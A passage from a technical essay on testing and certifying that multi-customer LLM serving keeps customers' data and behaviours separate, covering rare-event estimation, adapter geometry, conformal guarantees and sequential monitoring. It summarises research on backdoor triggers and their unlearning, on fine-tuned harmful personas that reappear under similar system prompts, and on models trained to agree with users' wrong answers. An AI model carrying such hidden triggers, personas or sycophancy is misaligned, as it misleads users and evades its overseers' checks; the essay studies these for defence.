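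The tester needs access to the model's probabilities and internal activations, and the steered model has to produce the same kinds of failure as the original. If the steered model copies the law firm's files verbatim but the original leaks them in paraphrase, the estimate will probably be too low. The method estimates how often a known prompt gets a rare answer, so it does not find rare prompts. Angell and colleagues report that harmless rewording can change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude.

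Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search over prompts and need only the model's answers. Their method, RareTrap, approaches a rare event in steps. In one experiment, they wanted to know how often random prompts made Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 20,000 tokens or more. They started with 1,000 prompts and kept the tenth with the longest answers, all above 878 tokens. From these they generated new prompts whose answers also exceeded 878 tokens, and again kept the top tenth, now above 1,719. The next step reached 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final group passed 20,000. The probability is the product of the steps:

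0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335.

This took 3,700 evaluations, in which ordinary sampling would have found about one such answer.

RareTrap needs a measure of severity that rises gradually. A planted string is either in the answer or not, so if none of the first 1,000 answers contains it, the method has no highest-scoring tenth to keep. A leakage test would need a graded marker, such as similarity to the source's documents, and would work only if prompts closer to the trigger score higher. The result also depends on the choice of prompts. Eshra and colleagues built their prompts from another model's vocabulary, and changing that model shifted some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. They say the estimates should not be read as rates in real use.

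### Bounds from inside the model

A provider that runs its own model can also read the probability of every possible next word. *BEAVER*, the verifier used for Chaudhary and colleagues' privacy certificates, uses these probabilities to search the tree of possible answers, extending the most likely unfinished answer first. If it has found safe answers with a total probability of 97% and leaking answers with a total of 1%, the probability of a leak is between 1% and 3%, because the remaining 2% has not been checked.

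In tests on privacy, insecure code and toxic language, the study's method proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based verifier did with the same budget. For every model and task, at least 42% of the prompts in the study's distributions of adversarial system prompts were risky, with 95% confidence.

Nazeri and colleagues guide a similar search with the model's internal activations, which lets it find much rarer answers. For one dangerous request to Llama 3.2 (3B), ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers and gave a confidence interval of 0 to 5.2%. With the same budget, the guided search proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4 in 10 million. The search adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds, so it always gives a lower bound. *BEAVER* points out that such a bound can prove that a model is unsafe but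 cannot prove that it is safe.

Both searches start from a given prompt. Even if a verifier checked every possible answer to each prompt, a tester drawing random prompts would still need about 3 million to find a trigger that occurs once in a million.

Srivastava's last theorem uses internal access to detect the trigger itself. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, decides whether a prompt has switched the model into its harmful state. If the probe correctly recognises a share α₁ of triggered prompts and a share α₀ of the others, its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. To estimate the harm in real use within a margin r, with a failure probability of at most η, the theorem requires

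18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

prompts from real use, and the same number of test prompts. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of prompt, a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this comes to about 1.5 million of each. The true requirement could be higher, because the proof treats every test prompt as informative about the harm on triggered prompts, although only those that the probe flags are.

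The theorem also assumes that the tester knows how accurate the probe is, which is difficult to establish for a trigger that nobody has found. Much of the guarantee comes from having prompts from real use. A provider with those prompts could estimate the leakage rate to within one percentage point, at the same confidence and without a probe, by running the model on about 18,400 of them and checking the answers for leaks.

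## Do separate parameters give separate behaviour?

A provider that runs its own models could try to avoid much of this sampling by comparing the configurations' weights. The idea is that two adapters that change the base model in unrelated directions should produce unrelated behaviour, so only pairs of similar adapters need testing. Whether this works depends on how the server uses the adapters. Separate parameters prevent leakage when the server runs each adapter alone. The evidence is much less reassuring when the server merges several adapters into one, or replaces them all with a single set of weights that behaves differently depending on the prompt.

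### How far random directions overlap

The usual measure of overlap treats each adapter's weights as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular, or orthogonal, ones. Random vectors provide a benchmark. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the angle θ between two random directions in p dimensions has a density proportional to (sin θ)^(p − 2). Averaging the absolute cosine over this density gives

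Γ(p/2) / (√π × Γ((p + 1)/2)) ≈ √(2/(πp)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In 128 dimensions, roughly the number in Cittela's test with 1,000 tenants, the average is about 0.07. (The value of 0.09 for that test is the root mean square, which is slightly higher.)

The largest cosine is much higher, because 1,000 directions form 499,500 unordered pairs. The chance that a given pair has an absolute cosine above t is roughly e^(−pt²/2). Multiplying this by the number of pairs and setting the result to 1 gives

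t = √(2 ln(499,500)/128) ≈ 0.45.

This estimate is slightly too high. Under the exact density, the largest cosine between any pair has a median of 0.41 and about a 4% chance of exceeding 0.45.

Some pairs can therefore overlap heavily even when the average is low. By chance, about 280 of the 499,500 pairs would have a cosine above 0.3. The square of the cosine is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. That share is 0.5% for a cosine of 0.07 and 17% for 0.41. If two customers' vectors were identical, their cosine of 1 would raise the average by only 0.000002. The average stays at 0.07 as the fleet grows, while the typical maximum rises to about 0.47 for 10,000 directions.

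Cai and colleagues suggest using the smallest angle between any two directions in a set to test whether the set is random. In this example, a cosine well above 0.45 would be good evidence that two vectors are related, but it would not show that either customer's data had leaked.

### Adapters that run alone

An adapter that is trained on only one customer's data and runs alone satisfies non-interference, meaning that other customers have no influence on the data, tone, advice or values in its answers. This does not prove that different customers' assistants behave differently.

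Independently trained adapters have a lot in common. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, analysed adapters for 49 to 101 users on each of four personalisation tasks. Each adapter changed 64 weight matrices with 4,096-dimensional outputs. For each matrix, they found the 32 output directions that best described the adapters of one group of users. These directions made up only 0.8% of the space, but they captured 54–68% of the squared length of other users' updates.

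Much of this overlap comes from the task. When the researchers shuffled the training examples among artificial users and trained new adapters, the main directions of these adapters still captured 38–54% of the real users' updates. Directions from real users captured 14–21 percentage points more, so part of the overlap reflects patterns that recur among real people. Each adapter learned from only one user's history, so the overlap is not evidence of leakage between users, and a provider that treated it as a warning sign would flag many harmless pairs.

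Data can also leak between two customers when their adapters have low overlap. Suppose one of the law firm's records enters the hospital's training data by mistake, and the part of the hospital's update that stores it has 1% of the update's length. That part can change the cosine between the two adapters by only about 0.01, which is too little to notice.

A cosine also gives a single number for each pair, but behaviour depends on the prompt. Sui and colleagues estimated how strengthening each shared direction would change a model's error on individual queries. On two classification tasks, differences between queries from the same user accounted for 83% and 61% of the variation in this effect.

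Shared structure also gives providers a reason to share parameters. Sui and colleagues' system, LINEUP, learns common components from one group of users and then describes each new user with eight numbers, whereas the private adapters in their comparison had 4.19 million. LINEUP had the best average score on all 12 measures. A new user's data changes only that user's eight numbers, so non-interference still protects new users from each other. It doesn't protect the original group, because their data shaped the components everyone uses.

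### Adapters merged into one

A provider might merge adapters for someone with access to several domains, such as the auditor who works for both the hospital and the retailer. Everyone who uses the merged adapter needs permission for all the data behind it, because non-interference no longer holds between its parts. Merged adapters can also interfere with each other, and many researchers have assumed that adapters closer to orthogonal would interfere less.

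Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 (8B) and Mistral (7B). They trained adapters on domains from four question-answering datasets, including SimpleQA, and merged two or three of its domains at a time. Their adapters use DoRA, a variant of LoRA that separates the direction of an update from its magnitude. One merging method averages the updates directly. The other averages the directions and magnitudes separately, in order to preserve the geometry. The table shows the share of SimpleQA questions that the merged adapters answered correctly:

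| Model | Domains merged | Direct average | Directions and magnitudes averaged separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2 | 0.532% | 0.532% |
| Llama | 3 | 0.527% | 0.525% |
| Mistral | 2 | 1.236% | 1.227% |
| Mistral | 3 | 1.234% | 1.222% |

The mean cosine between adapters was 0.147 for Llama and 0.097 for Mistral, far higher than chance would produce. Random updates to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.0002. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues found that neither the cosine nor a measure of orthogonality was a good predictor of how well a merged adapter worked. They suggest that the interference arises later, when both adapters' effects pass through the same nonlinear layers.

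But the scores are too low to tell the methods apart. In a separate test on three domains, Llama answered 0.66% of questions correctly without a domain adapter and 12.4% with the right one. The merged adapters scored about 0.53%, so both methods may have destroyed nearly everything the adapters had learned. Elsewhere in the study, a single adapter raised the SimpleQA score by only about one percentage point, so the tests may not be directly comparable.

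If two updates have the same length and a cosine of c, the two methods also give results that point in the same direction. The direct average is √((1 + c)/2) times as long as the other result, or 0.76 times as long when c is 0.147. Neither method makes the adapters more orthogonal, so comparing them is a weak test of whether orthogonality would help.

In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested orthogonality more directly. They merged adapters that each represented a concept, such as an object or a style, and forced the adapters' outputs to be strictly orthogonal. This prevented direct interference but did not separate the concepts. Similarly, across the 200 merged pairs in *Mostly Reading*, the distance between the adapters' weights did not predict the change in accuracy.

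Orthogonal updates can have the same effect on some inputs. Suppose one update is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 1, and another is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1. They are orthogonal because the products of their matching entries sum to 1 − 1 = 0. But both map the input (1, 0) to (1, 0), and a customer's prompts may mostly resemble that input. Nonlinear layers create further interactions. If a unit in a later layer activates only when its input exceeds 1, and each adapter contributes 0.6, the unit stays off with either adapter alone but activates with both.

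Other researchers are more optimistic about orthogonality. *LoRI* (2025) fixes one of each adapter's two matrices at random values, which makes the adapters nearly orthogonal, and argues that they can then merge with little interference. *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation* (2025) describes an earlier method that pushes adapters towards orthogonality and works better than simply adding them, especially when their domains are dissimilar. Both sides could be right if orthogonality removes only some interference, but less interference doesn't mean less leakage.

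### Two readings of the same privacy score

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also measured the Domain Distinguishability Index, which Jayaraman and colleagues introduced in *Permissioned LLMs*. It shows how well an auditor can tell the active adapter's training records from another domain's. For Llama, the average over three domains was 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues treat this as a privacy weakness, whereas Jayaraman and colleagues call the index a form of "access advantage" and treat a higher score as better separation.

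The two readings of a high score assume different observers. Hospital staff who have permission to use the hospital's adapter learn no secret when they recognise its records, and the score confirms that the adapter specialised in the hospital's material. But if the hospital's assistant is open to the public, a high score is a privacy risk, because a stranger who should not know which records were in the training data might use the assistant to work out that a particular person was a patient.

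A score of 0.65 is therefore unsatisfying on either reading, and neither reading measures leakage between customers. The score is also uncertain, because the score for the history domain had a standard deviation of 0.26 between runs.

### Several behaviours in one set of weights

A provider could also train one set of weights on several customers' data and use a label or system prompt to select each customer's behaviour. Separation then depends entirely on what the model has learned to associate with each label or prompt.

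*Conditional misalignment* shows how easily those associations can spread. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were harmful, all from one recognisable category. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when the researchers reworded three of them to mention a related theme, 1.4–8.7% of the answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed insecure computer code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to general questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25% with a system prompt that resembled the format of the code.

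Tying the unwanted behaviour to a system prompt did not fully contain it. The researchers trained ten models to adopt a harmful persona under a particular system prompt, hoping the persona would not appear without it. Seven claimed to be that persona in at most 1% of answers without a system prompt. With the training prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Some prompts that shared only a few words with the training prompt, and an instruction to do the opposite, also brought the persona back, though the rates varied widely between models. Customers' system prompts often have similar wording, so one customer's prompt might activate behaviour the model learned for another.

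One remedy is a label that nobody can type. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, added a new token to a model's vocabulary and taught the model to associate it with an unwanted trait. They then fine-tuned the model on examples of that trait with the token as a label, and removed the token before deployment. The trigger rate measures how often misaligned answers appear when a user types the plain English description of the trait or a close variation. Africa and Holmes use "leakage" for the trait's appearance when nobody asks for it. The table averages their results for three models trained on dangerous sports or financial advice:

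| Label during training | Trigger rate | Leakage (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 17.9% | 0.126 |
| New token with no special meaning | 2.0% | 0.152 |
| New token trained to represent the trait | 1.8% | 0.129 |

Hiding the label reduced the trigger rate by a factor of ten but did not reduce leakage. In another task, the training data taught models to agree with users' wrong answers. Qwen, one of the three models, did so 27% of the time after training with the hidden label and 30% after training without any label. Africa and Holmes conclude that an unreachable label is necessary but not sufficient to prevent leakage. The trait leaked more when fine-tuning shifted a model's normal behaviour further towards it.

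They also tested GRAFT, which directs what the model learns from flagged examples into a separate set of parameters that the developer deletes before deployment. GRAFT leaked less than the hidden label in 11 of 12 comparisons on the main tasks, which is fairly direct evidence that separating parameters helps to separate behaviour. But GRAFT also often removed wanted behaviour. In the sports task, Gemma gave useful historical background in 13% of answers with GRAFT and 89% with the hidden label.

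Removing one behaviour from shared weights can affect others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied eight triggers in each of six models. Each trigger was a short sequence of words that made the model do something specific, such as switch language or write in capitals. The researchers trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 (8B), removing the trigger for German also suppressed the trigger for French, while the same amount of training on ordinary text suppressed neither.

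Most of these effects were symmetric, but some weren't. Two triggers that made the model write a fixed sentence still worked after the other kinds were removed, but removing either of them weakened some of the others. Nearly all the triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that form.

Bouger and colleagues could account for much of this from the model's activations. For each target trigger, they compared the shift in activations from removing another trigger with the shift from removing the target itself. The more similar the two shifts were, the less often the target trigger still worked after the other was removed, with an overall rank correlation between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model. This is a much stronger relationship than anyone has found between the angles of adapters and the effects of merging them. But it is not yet an easy way to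 choose which pairs to test, because the tester has to know the target trigger and run the training that removes it. Some correlation is also inevitable, because any training that disables the target trigger will tend to shift the activations in a similar way.

### Instructions in one context

Two sets of instructions in the same context have even less separating them, because the model processes any heading between them as more text.

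Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, tested a job-search agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and scores how well a candidate's CV matches a job description. They added an irrelevant job category, for chefs, to a rules file the agent reads. Across 12 job descriptions, the average score rose by 0.17 on a scale of 1 to 5 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.31). The effect size, which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, was 0.63. Neither adding 200 lines of unrelated instructions nor changing the formatting had a detectable effect. None of the agent's recommendations changed in any condition.

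This is weak evidence from a single model and a single system. Lin and Liu's 144 trials covered only 12 job descriptions, and an ordinary paired test on an effect of this size would give a p-value of about 0.05. The instructions also didn't belong to different customers. The result matters most for providers that put several customers' text into one context, for example through a pooled memory. Giving each customer a separate context removes this route for leaks.

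Lin and Liu expect a change in one set of instructions to have more effect on scores that are closer to it in meaning. That would be a reason to test related pairs first, but they have not checked whether it is true.

### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies measured a leakage matrix, so nobody knows how well geometry would identify leaking pairs. Researchers could find out with 200 synthetic customers, whose training data would each contain a planted string and a distinctive habit. They would train an adapter for each customer and record the cosine between every two adapters, along with the similarity of their effects on activations and simple facts such as the customer's industry. They would then measure leakage among the 39,800 ordered pairs in three arrangements:

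- **Isolated adapters.** Scanning for every marker would take 59,800 outputs, at 299 prompts per customer. This arrangement is a control. Any marker that appears in another customer's output must come from the base model, from chance or from a similarity between the customers, so a correlation between cosine and markers here would be a false alarm.
- **Merged adapters.** Merging every two adapters in turn and testing each ordered pair with 299 prompts would take about 11.9 million outputs. The researchers could compare each result with the target's own adapter running alone, which avoids the problems of using the base model as the baseline.
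- **One set of weights with a label for each customer.** Prompts that resemble each source's training data would be essential here, because leaks may depend on context. That again means about 11.9 million outputs. Removing a source for comparison would require training the model again without that customer, or 200 extra runs to cover everyone.

The researchers should choose their predictive measure on one group of customers and test it on another, because pairs that share a customer are not independent. They should also check whether the measure finds the worst pairs, since it could correlate well with leakage on average and still miss them. Suppose 100 of the 39,800 pairs leak. If the measure is no better than chance, the 398 pairs with the highest predicted risk will contain about one leak. If those pairs contain 50, a tester who starts there will find leaks about 50 times as fast as with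 random sampling. But the other 50 leaks would be among the remaining 39,402 pairs, and the provider would still have to sample those at random to certify them.

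## Does a certificate hold for new customers and updated models?

A test certifies configurations only as they were when tested. Providers keep adding customers, retraining adapters and replacing base models, and each change creates untested pairs of configurations. A provider can still offer some guarantee to future customers if they resemble earlier ones. It can also monitor for leaks after release.

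### How quickly test results expire

One new customer adds 2N ordered pairs to a fleet of N configurations. For a fleet of 10,000, that is 20,000 pairs, or about 6 million outputs at 299 prompts per pair. If the provider replaces 1% of the 10,000 configurations every day, the 100 new versions belong to 1,989,900 ordered pairs, and testing those pairs would take about 595 million outputs a day. If the provider picks the configurations to replace at random, then after 35 days half of the pairs in the original certificate will include at least one configuration that has been replaced.

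Repeating a marker scan takes much less computation. The provider plants new strings in the 100 new versions and runs all 10,000 configurations again, because a new string could turn up in any configuration. This takes about 3 million outputs a day.

A certificate for the share of leaking pairs weakens more gradually. If fewer than 1% of pairs leak today and every new pair leaks, the share can reach 3% after a day and 14% after a week. A fresh sample of 299 pairs restores the 1% bound and requires 89,401 outputs. But if the provider drew a new sample every day for a year and the true share stayed at exactly 1%, about 18 of the 365 samples would pass by chance.

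A new base model voids every test result, because it changes what every configuration writes and the baseline for the leakage rate. New serving software may matter too. Kliukovkin cites research in which changing the software that runs a model alone shifted its benchmark scores.

The 1% daily turnover is only an illustration, because there is little public data on adapter use, but there are signs that turnover can be high. Kliukovkin notes that serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang load and unload adapters while running. Some platforms retrain adapters continuously, and one, MinT, has a catalogue of a million adapter revisions, though its serving tests kept only 64 ready for use. Kliukovkin adds that researchers have barely studied rollback, the return to an earlier revision. After a rollback, the old adapter runs alongside a different set of configurations, so its old test results apply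 only to pairs in which the other configuration has not changed.

### A promise to the next customer

A provider can't test future customers, but it can measure how much leakage varies among existing ones. Suppose it builds a fixed panel of 20 synthetic reference configurations with planted markers. It tests each customer against every panel member in both directions, with 299 prompts in each direction. The customer's score is the highest share of prompts that leaked among these 40 tests. One score takes 11,960 outputs, so scoring 1,000 customers takes about 12 million. The number of outputs grows in proportion to the number of customers instead of its square.

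Suppose the customers are exchangeable, so that their order carries no information. Then each of the 1,000 existing customers and the next one is equally likely to have a score above all the others. At most one of them can, so these 1,001 equal probabilities add up to no more than 1. Therefore

P(next score > all 1,000 earlier scores) ≤ 1/1,001.

Ties only make this less likely. By the same reasoning, the next score exceeds the 50th-highest earlier score with probability at most 50/1,001, or just under 5%. This is a simple case of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past scores to bound the next one without assuming a particular distribution.

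The figure of 1 in 1,001 is an average over possible draws of the first 1,000 customers as well as the next one. A provider that already has its 1,000 scores may have drawn an unusually harmless group. If customers are independent draws from one population, the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of future customers (about 1 in 334) would exceed this group's worst score.

The promise also covers only leaks to and from the panel. It is informative about the newcomer's pairs with real customers only if panel members leak the way real customers do.

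### Several answers from each customer

The provider may want a limit for single answers, such as a limit on how closely an answer resembles another customer's records. Answers from one customer tend to be alike, so 299 answers from each of 1,000 customers are not 299,000 exchangeable answers. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) solves this problem for grouped data, such as children from different classrooms. It assumes that the groups are exchangeable with each other and that the observations within each group are too.

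Lee and colleagues' method gives each of K groups a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its observations. The remaining 1/(K + 1) stands for the unseen group, whose score the method treats as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score with at least 1 − α of the total weight at or below it. They prove that an observation from a new group stays within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. If no two scores are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1), so for 1,000 customers and α = 5% it lies between 95% and 95.2%.

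Collecting more answers cannot make up for having too few customers. With 18 customers, the unseen customer has a weight of 1/19, or 5.3%, so the 95% threshold is infinite even if each customer supplies a million answers. A finite 95% threshold requires at least 19 customers.

Once a new customer has supplied some answers, the provider could base the guarantee on those alone. According to *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018), this requires more than 1/α − 1 observations, which is more than 19 for a 95% guarantee and more than 1,000 for an error rate of 1 in 1,001. In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) combine a smaller number with data from earlier groups. They pick a random earlier group with more observations than the new one, and treat the new group as if it will eventually reach that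 size. They use half of the new group's observations to adjust the score to the new group, and the other half to help set the threshold. Their proof assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its behaviour, which would be false if busy assistants leaked more than quiet ones.

Predicting the newcomer's individual pairs is harder. Lunde, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Dyadic Regression Under Complex Missingness*, study tables of pairs whose probabilities stay the same when the members are relabelled, which shuffles rows and columns together. That assumption suits a leakage matrix, but their guarantee for tables of any size covers only observed entries. For missing entries, they prove a guarantee that holds as the table grows, but it assumes a model of why entries are missing and requires that there not be too many gaps, and a new customer's row and column are completely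 empty.

### When the next customer is different

A small average risk adds up over many customers. If another 10,000 exchangeable customers join, about ten could have scores worse than any of the original 1,000.

The risk may also be concentrated in one kind of customer. If hospitals make up 5% of customers, a 95% threshold can be valid on average even though every hospital exceeds it. Lee and colleagues note that their guarantee does not hold for a new case with particular features. They cite proofs that no method can give a useful guarantee for every value of a continuous feature without further assumptions. A provider with enough hospitals can set a threshold from hospital scores alone. If it has scored 40 hospitals, the probability that the next one's score will exceed the worst of those 40 is at most 1/41, or about 2.4%.

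The guarantee fails altogether when the order in which customers sign up carries information. A provider might sign up small shops in its first year and hospitals in its second, and the shops' scores would then be a poor guide to the hospitals' scores. Customers can also break the assumption by choosing their configurations after seeing the test. Someone who knows the panel's prompts could write instructions that prevent leaks only on those prompts. Even honest customers cause a problem if they revise their configurations until they get a good score, because the best of several attempts isn't comparable with other customers' first attempts.

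### Deciding which updates need a full test

When an existing customer's adapter changes, the provider can compare the new version with the one it certified. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) send the same prompts to both versions and score the answers for a behaviour such as toxicity. A small neural network learns to tell the two sets of scores apart, and the test raises an alarm once the network has succeeded often enough. The tester can set a tolerance for small changes.

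Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training. With Llama 3 (8B), the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts, while false alarms stayed below 5%. But it missed the change in the remaining runs, so an updated model that raises no alarm may still behave differently. An updated model could also start leaking one customer's records without any change in its toxicity score.

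A provider might still use a quick check of this kind to decide which updates get the full test. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) examines the same decision for product teams that want to release changes without a live experiment. The quick check has to predict the real outcome, and the relationship between the two in past changes has to hold for the next change. Schultzberg calls this second condition the strongest assumption in the analysis. In 183 past changes from the archive of the website Upworthy, the relationship was so weak that the decision rule sent every change to a live experiment.

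Even a good check can stop working unnoticed, because once updates that pass it skip the full test, the provider no longer learns whether they leak. Schultzberg proposes fully testing a random share of the updates that pass. In the fleet with 100 changed configurations a day, fully testing five would take about 30 million outputs, compared with 595 million for all 100.

### Betting on leaks after release

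After release, the provider can examine real answers as they arrive. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every answer, and stops as soon as it looks significant, is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. An e-value avoids this problem. It is a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

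A bet is one way to construct an e-value. Take the null hypothesis that at most one in 1,000 of the hospital's answers contains another customer's marker. The tester starts with a wealth of 1, multiplies it by 10 after each leak, and multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, after each clean answer. If the true rate is exactly one in 1,000, the expected multiplier is

0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × (0.99/0.999) = 0.01 + 0.99 = 1.

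The tester therefore can't expect to profit, and expects to lose at lower leak rates. If 1% of answers leak, the expected multiplier is 1.08 and the wealth tends to grow. The answers need not be independent, as long as the chance that the next answer leaks, given all the earlier ones, is at most one in 1,000.

Ville's inequality limits how often luck produces a large wealth. If the null hypothesis is true,

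P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the tester stops betting when the wealth reaches 20. Stopping can't turn a fair or losing game into a profitable one, so the expected wealth is still at most 1. Every run that reaches 20 contributes at least 20 to that average, so at most one run in 20 can reach it. This bound covers the whole game, so the tester can check the wealth after every answer and stop at any time. A tester who raises an alarm at a wealth of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

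Monitoring detects leaks only after they begin. In this example, a single leak raises the wealth to 10 at most, so the alarm needs at least two leaks. If 1% of answers leak from the start, the alarm sounds after about 300 answers on average, or a month of traffic for an assistant that gets ten requests a day.

The absence of an alarm does not certify a low leak rate, because a leak may be too recent or too rare to have triggered one, or the detector may not recognise it. To certify a low rate, the tester has to bet against the null hypothesis that at least 1% of answers leak. If the tester stakes everything on clean answers, each clean answer multiplies the tester's wealth by 1/0.99. The wealth passes 20 after 299 clean answers, the same number as in the zero-failure rule. The result applies only to the period in which those answers arrived, because a new adapter or a change in what users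 ask could start a leak later.

### Leaks that begin late

The simple bet takes longer to detect a leak that starts after many clean answers. After 1,000 clean answers, the wealth has fallen to about 0.0001, so a 1% leak that starts then takes roughly 900 more answers to detect. An e-detector solves this by starting a new bet at every step and adding up their wealth. Old losses then can't cancel new gains, but the expected total after t steps can be as high as t, even without a leak. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, explain that an alarm level of b therefore guarantees at least b steps on average before the first false alarm, but doesn't guarantee a small chance of ever having one.

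This conflicts with controlling the false discovery rate. Suppose no customer's assistant leaks, and the provider waits for the first alarm before reporting anyone. If the average wait is finite, an alarm will eventually come, even if it takes 10,000 steps, and every customer in that report will have been wrongly flagged.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the ratio of the error rate to the expected length of monitoring. To keep the false discovery rate within 5% over an average of 10,000 steps, a provider would set the limit at 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. If no assistant leaks, the first false alarm then comes after at least 200,000 steps on average.

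### Combining evidence from many customers

With 1,000 customers, the provider runs 1,000 bets at once. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways to combine such bets into one alarm for the whole system. The Bonferroni rule triggers the alarm when the wealth of any one bet reaches k/α, where k is the number of customers. With 1,000 customers and α = 5%, that threshold is 20,000. Other rules trigger it when the average wealth, or the product of all the wealths, reaches 1/α, which is 20. A balanced rule uses half the average plus half the product.

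If each of the 1,000 customers has a wealth of only 1.003, the product is 20, while the average is 1.003. If instead one customer has a wealth of 20,000 and the other 999 each have 0.99, both the Bonferroni rule and the average trigger an alarm, but the product does not, because it is only about 0.87.

Bharti and colleagues prove upper limits on the expected time to an alarm. The table shows how these limits grow for many customers and a small α, without constants:

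| Rule | One customer's assistant leaks | All customers' assistants leak |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) + ln k |
| Average | ln(1/α) + ln k | ln(1/α) |
| Product | ln(1/α) + k ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |
| Balanced | ln(1/α) + ln k | (1/k) ln(1/α) |

They also simulated 250 streams of data. When only a few streams had a problem (the paper gives both 1% and 5%), the Bonferroni rule and the average raised an alarm soonest, and the product had raised none after 1,000 steps. With problems in 30% of streams, all four rules took about the same time. With 75%, the product and the balanced rule were quickest, usually needing no more than 50 steps. The results were similar for a medical image classifier that Bharti and colleagues audited on ten kinds of image.

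A provider rarely knows whether a leak will affect one customer or many. A wrongly routed adapter might affect one customer, while a new base model could make every assistant leak slightly. The balanced rule is therefore a sensible default if the customers' data are independent. Multiplying the wealths requires that independence, which a fault in a shared cache would violate if it caused false matches for many customers at once. Averaging the wealths does not require independence, but each bet must remain fair to someone who can see all the other customers' data.

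An alarm for the whole system doesn't identify the customers involved. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) gives a method for identifying the affected streams even when streams join and leave. Its basic rule finds the largest number r for which r streams have e-values of at least K/(rα), where K is the maximum number of active streams, and reports those r streams. In a fleet of up to 10,000 customers with α = 5%, reporting one customer requires an e-value of 200,000, but reporting 100 requires only 2,000 for each. The rule keeps the false discovery rate within 5% at every fixed time, even if the streams depend on each other. The provider has to specify in advance how the data behave before and after a leak begins, which is difficult for a kind of leak that nobody has seen.

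### Auditors who follow their suspicions

Passive monitoring covers only the prompts users happen to send. An auditor can actively look for leaks, and e-values allow the auditor to choose each new prompt based on earlier answers. Suppose the null hypothesis is that no sizeable group of prompts leaks more than 1% of the time, and the auditor suspects that questions about a client shared by the hospital and the law firm leak half the time. A leak on such a question multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.5/0.01 = 50, so a leak in the first answer is enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

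Zhou and colleagues tested this approach on software that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The software's output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time across 28 categories. Their automated auditor wasn't given the categories, but it came to focus on the ones where the software did badly. In a simulation with a known fault, an auditor who knew where to look could prove the fault existed with 15–25 cases.

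Passing an audit takes longer than failing one and proves less. Zhou and colleagues give the auditor a budget of m cases in which to find a fault, and prove that no valid test can reliably establish a pass before the auditor has used them all. At a 1% threshold, their test would then need at least another 299 clean answers, so an audit with a budget of 200 cases would take about 500 in total.

In simulations, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed faulty systems. A pass can show that a system is sound only if the auditor would eventually find any fault that exists. Even then, it covers only faults that affect a minimum share of cases, which was 5% in these experiments. It would not cover a leak that only one prompt in a million triggers.

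### What each guarantee has to redo

Guarantees that come from the system's design hold through some changes better than test results do. But retraining a differentially private shared component weakens its guarantee, because the ε values of successive versions trained on the same data add up. Under this basic rule, twelve monthly versions with ε = 1 each have a combined guarantee of only ε = 12 for the year.

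The table shows the work for a fleet of 1,000, with 299 prompts per pair wherever the provider runs tests:

| Guarantee | New customer | Changed adapter | New base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of pairs | None at first, as the bound rises by at most 0.2 percentage points | None at first, for the same reason | A new sample, or 89,401 outputs |
| Separate test of every pair | 2,000 pairs, or 598,000 outputs | 1,998 pairs, or about 597,000 outputs | 999,000 pairs, or about 299 million outputs |
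| Marker scan | About 299,000 outputs | About 299,000 outputs | About 299,000 outputs |
| Separation by construction | Check one training run and the new routing rule | Check one training run | Retrain all adapters, check 1,000 training runs, and confirm that no customer's data went into the base model |
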